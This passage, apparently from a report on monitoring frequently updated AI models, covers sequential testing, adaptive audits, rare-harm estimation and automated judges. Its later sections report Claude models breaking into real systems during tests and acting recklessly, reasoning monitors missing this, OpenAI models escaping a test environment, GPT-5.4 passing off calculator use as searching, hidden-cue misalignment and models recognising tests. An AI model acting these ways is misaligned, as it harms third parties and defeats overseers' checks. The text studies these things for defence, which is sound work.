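Their method repeatedly estimates how recent notes differ from earlier ones, bets on that difference, and compares each new note with a small reference set from before the change. Its false-alarm guarantee strictly holds only as the reference set becomes large, but 30 examples were enough in their tests. They tried it on notes from the 60 days before and after a known model update in the rheumatology department. Versions that kept adjusting their estimates detected the update substantially faster than methods with a fixed measure.

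One version used a language model to describe the change. After the update, doctors less often had to restructure the drafts or remove unnecessary text. Many of the rheumatologists also said the notes had improved, so the detected change was real and helpful. Someone still has to judge whether a detected change is harmful. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a language model may identify something that changed alongside the real cause.

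### Why a guarantee for one version does not cover the next

Evidence about one version's accuracy does not establish how accurate the next version will be, even if the two differ only slightly. The monitor can handle this in two ways.

Restarting the evidence at 1 for every version gives a clear result for each one. But if each version runs for five hours, a slice with 500 marked cases a week gets only about 15 cases per version, and detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes about 75.

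The monitor can use all the cases by continuing the same e-process across versions. The test remains valid if the null hypothesis becomes "every version so far has been at least 90% accurate in this slice", because under that hypothesis each case's multiplier is at most 1 on average, whichever version answered. An alarm then means that at least one version was less than 90% accurate in the slice, but it doesn't identify which.

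An average over versions can hide a drop in the latest one. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) monitors the average error over all periods so far. If 33 versions are 92% accurate in a slice and the 34th is 70% accurate, the average accuracy is still above 91%.

The operator must also keep the marked cases out of training. Otherwise later versions could learn the answers and do better on those cases than on new ones, which would invalidate the test.

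### An auditor who chooses subgroups along the way

Expert marking is so expensive that many teams test only 10 to 50 cases, choosing each based on earlier results. Ordinary statistical methods are not valid when cases are chosen this way. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, by Zhou, Vossler and three colleagues, uses e-processes to draw valid conclusions from such tests.

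The auditor first sets a target accuracy, a minimum subgroup size and a *budget*, the number of cases to use for exploring. In the experiments, a subgroup failed if it had at least 5% of cases and accuracy below the target. At each step, the auditor picks a subgroup, draws a random case from it and has the answer marked. The marked cases then count as evidence against two opposing null hypotheses.

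| Name | Null hypothesis | What rejecting it means |
|---|---|---|
| Model's null | Every large enough subgroup meets the target | A failing subgroup exists |
| Auditor's null | By the end of the budget, the auditor will have settled on failing subgroups | The model passes this audit |

To test the model's null, the auditor multiplies the evidence as in the earlier example. The choice of subgroup cannot cause extra false alarms, because if every subgroup meets the target, the average multiplier is at most 1 whichever subgroup the auditor picks. The auditor can therefore report a failure as soon as the evidence reaches 20.

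Passing a model takes longer. The researchers prove that before the budget runs out, no valid test can pass a model more often than the test's permitted rate of false passes, even if the model deserves to pass. If that rate is 5%, a deserving model has at most a 5% chance of passing early.

Two audits with a budget of 40 cases could have the same first 39 cases, until one auditor discovers a failing subgroup at case 40 and keeps sampling from it. No test could tell the audits apart at case 39, so a test that often passed one model by then would pass the other just as often. The evidence for a pass therefore starts to accumulate only at the end of the budget. With a target of 85%, even a perfect run then needs 19 correct answers after that point for the evidence to reach 20.

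The two null hypotheses cannot both be true, so the auditor can test each at 5% without a correction. But they can both be false if a model has a failing subgroup and the auditor never finds it. The researchers prove that the hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget grows only if the auditor's method is certain to end up in a failing subgroup whenever one exists.

### Results from simulated and real audits

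The first experiment used 448 difficult science questions from the GPQA benchmark. The researchers simulated which answers were right, so they knew where the failures were. The target accuracy was 85%, and biology and physics always met it. Chemistry accuracy ranged from 25–40% in the worst case to 60–77% in the mildest, and one model had no failures. Each audit had a budget of 40 cases and a maximum of 250, and the researchers ran every setting 100 times.

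The automated auditor retrained a small set of neural networks after each answer to predict where the model would fail. If it predicted a failing subgroup, it sampled from that subgroup. Otherwise, it explored. It found failures substantially more often than auditors with a fixed plan. The most successful e-process adjusted the size of its bets and allowed for a period when the auditor was still learning. An auditor who already knew the failing subgroup could prove the failure with as few as 15–25 cases.

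The fixed plans often passed models that had a failing subgroup. These passes were statistically correct, since the auditor's null was false, but a customer could easily take them as evidence that the model worked for everyone. When the model had no failing subgroup, better auditors needed more cases to pass it.

The second experiment used a real system that extracts patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. It covered 81 notes and 28 categories, or 2,268 comparisons with human annotators. Agreement was 88% overall, but by category it ranged from 58% for identifying high-priority patients to 100% for the date of last substance use. Eleven categories were below the target of 83%.

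The auditor saw the text of the notes and the category definitions but not the accuracy of each category. Over 40 repeated audits, it sampled more often from categories where the system was less accurate (the correlation between accuracy and sampling frequency was −0.84). The same e-process again detected failures most often and with the fewest cases, except when the auditor knew a weak category in advance.

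A pass from a weak auditor is little evidence that the model is safe for every subgroup. If the auditor never tries questions about children's medicines with weights in pounds, the model can pass while recommending dangerous doses. Even a perfect auditor in these experiments would have ignored subgroups below 5% of cases. A report of a pass should state how the auditor chose cases, the budget and the minimum subgroup size. It should also name the version, because the next update needs its own audit. A failure is more reliable evidence, because a weak auditor is no more likely than a strong one to raise a false alarm.

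### A schedule that links evidence to action

A monitor cannot run a full audit every five hours, but can combine quick checks with slower ones.

| When | What the monitor does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Before every release | Runs automatic tests on a set of cases from each slice | Blocks the update if it fails a critical test |
| Continuously | Updates the evidence for a loss since the frozen baseline | Continues while the evidence stays below 20 |
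| At a first alarm | Collects fresh cases from the affected slice | Holds further updates |
| When fresh evidence of a loss reaches 20 | Reports a confirmed loss | Rolls back |
| When the confidence sequence rules out a loss beyond the tolerance | Reports that the slice has passed | Releases the held updates |

The automatic tests can catch only large failures because each slice has few cases. The monitor should regularly replace some cases, or the operator may choose versions that just happen to do well on them.

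The comparison with the frozen baseline detects smaller losses. It can use the earlier method for paired cases, adjusted for the permitted decline. With a tolerance of 2 points, one suitable set of multipliers is 1.327 for a case that got worse, 0.66 for a case that got better and 0.993 for an unchanged case. It then takes about 580 cases to detect a 5-point fall in which 7% of cases get worse and 2% get better. At 500 cases a week, the system would go through nearly 40 versions in that time. If 41% of cases got worse and 2% got better, as might happen when a model confuses pounds with kilograms, about 30 cases would be enough.

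If the monitor keeps one e-process per slice running across versions, 200 unharmed slices will produce at most ten false first alarms on average over the life of the test, compared with 340 a week under the original procedure. Testing those ten on fresh cases should lead to no more than one false rollback over the life of two such tests. Because an e-process responds slowly after a long good record, the monitor should also run a change detector on the most important slices, even though it will raise false alarms more often.

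For slices where a fault could be fatal, the threshold for the first alarm can be 5 instead of 20. Each unharmed slice then has at most a 20% chance of a false alarm, so four such slices add at most 0.8 false alarms on average. Getting an earlier warning seems worth that increase.

The fresh sample should compare the frozen version with the version now in use, because a later update may already have fixed the fault. When the sample neither confirms a loss nor rules one out, the operator should keep holding updates if the possible harm is severe, and otherwise release them while the monitor collects more cases. If the hold has a fixed deadline, the monitor can adjust the bets to suit it. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) studies this problem.

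A rollback should return to the last version that did well on the slice, which may be dozens of updates old. The monitor should check that version on the other slices too, since going back could undo improvements for other people. The operator also needs to remove or correct the feedback that the harmful version collected, or the next round of training could bring the fault back.

Finally, the operator can keep a small random group of users on the frozen version to see how people react to the newer versions, which rerunning old requests cannot show. With 500,000 users and 5% of them in the group, a slice with 2% of users would have 500 people on the frozen version and 9,500 on newer ones. If each person counts as one result, including those who have since left, a single test would detect a fall from 90% to 85% about 95% of the time.

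## What monitoring cannot detect

Five hundred users on a frozen version are enough to detect a 5-point fall in a subgroup's score, but the worst harms are often far rarer. If an update makes a chatbot encourage self-harm in one conversation in a thousand, average scores barely move, even though a chatbot with a million conversations a day would do this a thousand times.

### Harms too rare to count

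Suppose experts read 3,000 independent, randomly chosen conversations and find no harm. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The experts can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%, but not that it is zero. In general, if they find no harm in *n* conversations, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*. If the 3,000 conversations instead came from only 300 people, and the harm tends to affect all of a person's conversations, the limit is closer to 3/300, or 1% of users.

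Comparing two versions takes much more data. Detecting a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% requires about 23,500 correctly labelled conversations per version, according to the earlier sample-size formula.

Oversampling reduces the work if the monitor knows which conversations to check. If all the harm occurs in the 1% of conversations that mention self-harm, the harm rate among those rises from 10% to 20%, and about 200 of them per version are enough to detect the rise. Experts then read 400 conversations in total instead of 47,000. But nobody reads the other 99%, so any harm there would be missed.

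OpenAI's pre-release tests have a similar limit. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes taking real ChatGPT conversations, removing the old model's last reply and having the new model write a replacement. Automated judges then count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In a product with a billion messages a day, behaviour that common would occur 5,000 times a day.

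The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, but some errors were much larger. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers mainly blame differences between the test setup and the live product. For GPT-5.4, assuming that rates would not change from the previous model worked about as well overall as the simulation. Among behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, the simulation gave the better forecast in 8 of 11 cases.

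### When the judge makes mistakes

Having people read 47,000 conversations is expensive, so operators use automated judges. Suppose 0.1% of conversations are harmful, and a judge flags 90% of the harmful ones (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of the harmless ones (its specificity). In 100,000 conversations, it would flag 90 of the 100 harmful ones, along with 999 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
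|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, or about 8%, are correct. OpenAI compares its search for conversations about mental health emergencies to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The false flags also make versions harder to compare. If harm doubles, the share of conversations flagged rises only from 1.09% to 1.18%, and detecting that takes about 222,000 conversations per version. If a change in the new version's writing style lowered the judge's specificity from 99% to 98.9%, the share would rise slightly more than if harm had doubled.

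*Two-stage review* removes most of this problem. The judge screens every conversation, and experts read only the ones it flags. If the experts make no mistakes, detecting the doubling takes about 26,000 conversations per version, and the experts read about 590 of them in total.

The second stage cannot recover harmful conversations that the judge missed. In the table, the judge missed 10 among nearly 99,000 unflagged conversations, so experts who read 1,000 of the unflagged conversations would probably find none. Planting known failures, as before, can reveal how many the judge misses, but only for harms that resemble the planted ones.

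Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used software to scan about 481 million transcripts, including tests and training runs, for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (1.9%) that the software flagged. The review found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. An earlier, faster search had missed a set of transcripts that included one of the four.

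Adding more judges helps less if they all make the same mistake. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the most serious incident it studied in depth. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor reached the same conclusion from reading its reasoning. A second stage should therefore use different evidence from the first, such as a record of which outside systems the model contacted.

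### Forecasting harms that have not happened yet

A test that asks each question once shows only whether that one reply was harmful. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimate each question's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's reply will show the harmful behaviour. One way to estimate it is to ask the same question hundreds of times. The highest probabilities in a small test can then be used to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of questions.

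Let $p_n$ be the probability that only one question in $n$ reaches or exceeds. They found that for large $n$ it roughly follows

$$-\log p_n = C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants fitted to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Each tenfold increase in the number of questions then multiplies $-\log p_n$ by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is two thirds.

| Worst question in | Chance of a harmful reply | Source |
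|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

Asking each of the 1,000 test questions once would almost certainly produce no harmful reply, but the forecast is that some question would produce one about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on attempts to get instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to decide whether a danger deserves attention, but too rough to show whether an update doubled it. The method also assumes that future questions will be like the test questions, and it only covers behaviour that someone has already named. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during live use,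 which could warn a monitor that a model is getting closer to a failure.

Estimating each probability by repetition is slow. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes sampling replies from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighting them. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the real model to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a case.

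*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a different method, which needs access only to a model's replies. It starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most severe replies, and looks for variations that produce replies at least as severe. If each round keeps the worst tenth, four rounds reach behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 prompts. The researchers used the method to study extremely long and repetitive replies. Their prompts are artificial, and they caution that the results do not estimate how often real users would encounter the behaviour.

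### Why no search can cover every subgroup

Even with unlimited data, finding the harmed subgroup could take too long. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing a large family of subgroups is essentially as hard as a well-studied problem called *agnostic learning*, which is finding a rule that predicts a yes-or-no label as well as possible when no available rule is perfect. They use a weak version, where the task is to find a rule that beats guessing whenever some rule in the family does so by a given margin.

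Finding a harmed group is the same task as finding a rule that predicts which changed answers got worse. Suppose an update changed 1,000 answers, making 500 worse and 500 better. Portuguese speakers on phones received 200 of these answers, of which 160 got worse. A rule that predicts "worse" for this group and "better" for everyone else is right 620 times (160 + 460), compared with 500 for guessing. Conversely, if any rule is right more than 500 times, the group for which it predicts "worse" must contain more answers that got worse than answers that got better.

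For some kinds of rules, including combinations of yes-or-no attributes, researchers have strong reasons to believe that no fast algorithm can solve agnostic learning, and therefore auditing, on every dataset.

This result concerns the hardest possible datasets, but a monitor has to search only one dataset. The equivalence holds for each dataset separately, so if an ordinary learning method can predict which answers got worse in the monitor's data, it can also find a harmed group there. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to search for unfairly treated groups defined by weighted combinations of 18 attributes. A monitor who considers only pairs or triples of attributes can often check all of them. The monitor can easily use fresh data to confirm a group found in any of these ways. The hardness result matters most when a search finds nothing, because the algorithm may have missed a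 harmed group.

*Multicalibration* uses the same kind of search to repair a model. A model is *calibrated* if events to which it gives an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) requires this to be approximately true within every group in a large collection, so that an overestimate for one group cannot cancel an underestimate for another. It proves that such a model always exists if the groups are large enough, and that it need not be much more complicated than the descriptions of the groups. Finding one involves searching for groups with wrong predictions, which is again an agnostic learning problem. Even a multicalibrated model can serve a group badly. If 30% of a group's members have a disease and the model gives each of them a 30% chance, it is calibrated for the group but useless for deciding which of them to treat.

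A monitor cannot show that every possible subset of users is unharmed, even with more computing power. Suppose a random sample of 1,000 answers contains 100 failures. One possible subset consists of those 100 answers and any collection of answers outside the sample. Its failure rate in the sample is 100%, but the sample does not show how many of its other answers failed. Even if the sample contained no failures, up to 0.3% of all answers could still be failures, and those failures would form a subset of their own.

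A monitor can draw conclusions about every group at once only if the family of groups is limited. If the family can divide the whole sample in every possible way, some group in it will match any pattern of errors, including one caused by chance. The usual measure of a family's richness is its *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that its groups can divide in every possible way. Kearns and colleagues show that for less rich families, a large enough sample gives a margin of error for every group.

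That margin applies to the gap multiplied by the group's share of the population. If the product is at most 0.005, a group with 10% of users can be at most 5 percentage points from the average, but a group with 1% can be up to 50 points away. For a group with 0.5% or less, the guarantee places no limit on the gap.

### Harms that leave no record

Some harms appear only after monitoring of the version that caused them has ended. If bad advice takes 30 days to cause harm and the system updates every five hours, it will have been updated 144 times by then. Keeping randomly chosen users on a frozen version for months can show that the newer versions caused harm, but not which ones. The operator also needs something to prompt another check after a month, such as a follow-up survey.

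Other harms build up across several sessions. Anthropic notes in its summary of the research on disempowerment that the risky patterns most often involve people who repeatedly ask Claude for guidance on personal, emotionally charged decisions. A judge that scores one conversation at a time could pass each of those conversations. Detecting growing dependence requires following the same person over weeks, and therefore keeping more private data.

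OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a model that writes short notes about serious safety concerns, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. In tests with sequences of conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI designed these tests to be hard, so the results do not show how many real cases the notes would catch. A monitor could score similar notes instead of storing whole conversations, but it would miss anything the model left out.

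AI systems can also harm people who don't use them. If an assistant drafts a cruel message and the user sends it, the recipient can't rate the assistant's response. Users who have left don't submit ratings either, but an operator can still survey them if it kept a list of its original users.

Some current users are missing from the data too. The simulation by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People with something sensitive to discuss may be especially likely to use temporary chats, so these exclusions could hide the conversations that matter most.

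### When a system changes the outcomes it is judged by

When a route planner predicts which road will be fastest, drivers can follow its advice and cause a traffic jam that makes the prediction wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses this example to introduce *performativity*, in which a prediction changes the outcome it predicts.

In ordinary machine learning, a model's expected loss is an average over data that the model does not affect. With performativity, the data depend on the model. If $\theta$ is the model and $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of cases that arises once people use it, its expected loss is

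$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

Changing $\theta$ changes both the predictions and the cases used to judge them, so a lower loss does not necessarily mean people are better off.

Suppose a learning app predicts each student's chance of passing an exam and gives only basic exercises to those below 50%. In one group, 60% of students pass with the full exercises and 40% pass with the basic ones. The model first predicts 60% for these students, so they get the full exercises. An update then lowers the prediction to 40%, so they get the basic ones. The model is perfectly calibrated for the group before and after the update, even though the update causes another fifth of the group to fail. Retraining on the new results will confirm the lower prediction.

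*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that predictions can always be accurate in this sense, however they influence the data, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. A monitor should therefore measure the outcome people care about, here the pass rate. An A/B test that randomly assigned students to the old or new version would reveal the 20-point fall.

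Random assignment is less reliable when users affect one another. A version of a navigation app that sends drivers down a side street may save time for the 1% who have it during a test, then cause a jam when everyone has it. An operator can assign whole cities instead of individual drivers, but then has far fewer units to compare. Residents of the side street may also suffer from the traffic even if they never use the app.

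### Misbehaviour nobody thought to measure

People design metrics to detect problems they have already imagined. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit nobody had imagined. After GPT-5.1's release, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI later traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage "Nerdy", a personality users could select. The reward tended to be higher for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

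The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The habit also spread to answers that did not use the Nerdy personality, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion during training even though the reward did not apply to those answers. The goblin mentions were mostly harmless, but a dangerous habit could spread the same way.

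How a monitor can find a new kind of misbehaviour depends on where it appears.

| Where it appears | Earlier methods that can reach it | What the monitor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Often enough to move a total | Comparing the text of old and new answers; change detection | Someone to recognise that the change is bad |
| Mainly in a recognisable group | Attribute search; clustering; comparing versions within slices | A score that registers the behaviour |
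| Only after a rare cue | Running both versions on requests that contain the cue | A way to guess the cue |

The goblin habit belongs in the first two rows. Comparing word counts between versions would have found it, and splitting the counts by personality would have shown where it was concentrated. OpenAI's simulated conversations could also have revealed the calculator trick before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. That result is encouraging, but it covers one fairly common behaviour, and the researchers ran the check afterwards.

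Rare cues are much harder to find, and recent research suggests that ordinary training can create them. In *emergent misalignment*, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. When the prompt came from someone bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for someone bored on a road trip.

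Suppose such a cue appears in one conversation in 10,000. The model would then misbehave about once in 115,000 conversations, and a random sample of 100,000 would have a 42% chance of containing no cases. A single case would be too few to form a cluster. But a tester who knew the cue and tried it 50 times would have a 99% chance of seeing the behaviour.

Later training can hide the problem from standard tests. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good conversation. The models could pass the standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt asked for answers formatted like code. An operator that responds to a fault by adding good data may therefore improve the model's test results while the fault remains. It is safer to go back to a version from before the bad data and retrain from there.

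Other researchers question how robust emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds that it depends heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing the data's format but not its content can greatly reduce it. These results make it hard to predict how often the problem would arise in a real product, especially since Dubiński and colleagues used purpose-built datasets. They do not make the problem easier to monitor, because if small details of format determine whether a model misbehaves, good behavior on a test in one format is weak evidence of good behavior in another.

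The cues resemble the training data, so that data is a good place to look for them. A monitor can cluster the feedback used for an update, pick out small groups of unusual examples, and write test questions that share their topics and formatting. This method will miss cues that nobody associates with the examples.

Signs that a conversation is a test can also change how a model behaves. When Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real use, it classified 99–100% of conversations from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could therefore pass standard tests, so replaying real conversations is a valuable additional check.

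### Complaints, experts, outsiders and incident reports

The goblin investigation began because users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar; no metric had flagged a problem. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to check for them too.

Complaints can reveal a problem nobody has thought of, and a single one can be enough to start an investigation. But users do not complain about faults they cannot see or do not mind, and those who expect the company to listen are more likely to complain. If 2% of harmed users complain, a fault that harms 100 people produces two complaints, which an operator could easily overlook among thousands about slow replies. A monitor should therefore use complaints to choose what to test, and never treat their absence as evidence of safety.

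Experts can notice a fault before it appears in any metric, as some testers did with the GPT-4o update. But they are more likely to notice the kinds of faults their training and experience have prepared them for, and a few testers see only a tiny part of a product's use. To make their concerns harder to dismiss, an operator can have testers write them down before anyone sees the A/B test results, and run a targeted test of each serious one before release.

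Outside researchers have less reason to protect the product, but OpenAI acknowledges that these researchers generally cannot see private conversations from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Misbehaviour rates estimated by replaying 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders can therefore make rough comparisons, but the people in WildChat agreed to publish their conversations and used much older models, so they may differ from the users most at risk.

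A company can give outsiders more access by contract. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, examine a wide range of transcripts and interview employees, initially for eight weeks. This access allows a much stronger audit than public data does, but it still depends on the company's consent and began only after the incidents.

Incident reports cannot show how common a problem is, because they cover only incidents that someone recognised and chose to disclose. They can, however, alert other companies to a shared fault. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, urged other laboratories to review their own records.

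The first explanation of an incident can also be wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it had concluded that the models were reasoning in a biased way and acting recklessly. Its pre-release tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was a simulation. Anthropic has since added one and expects other gaps remain.
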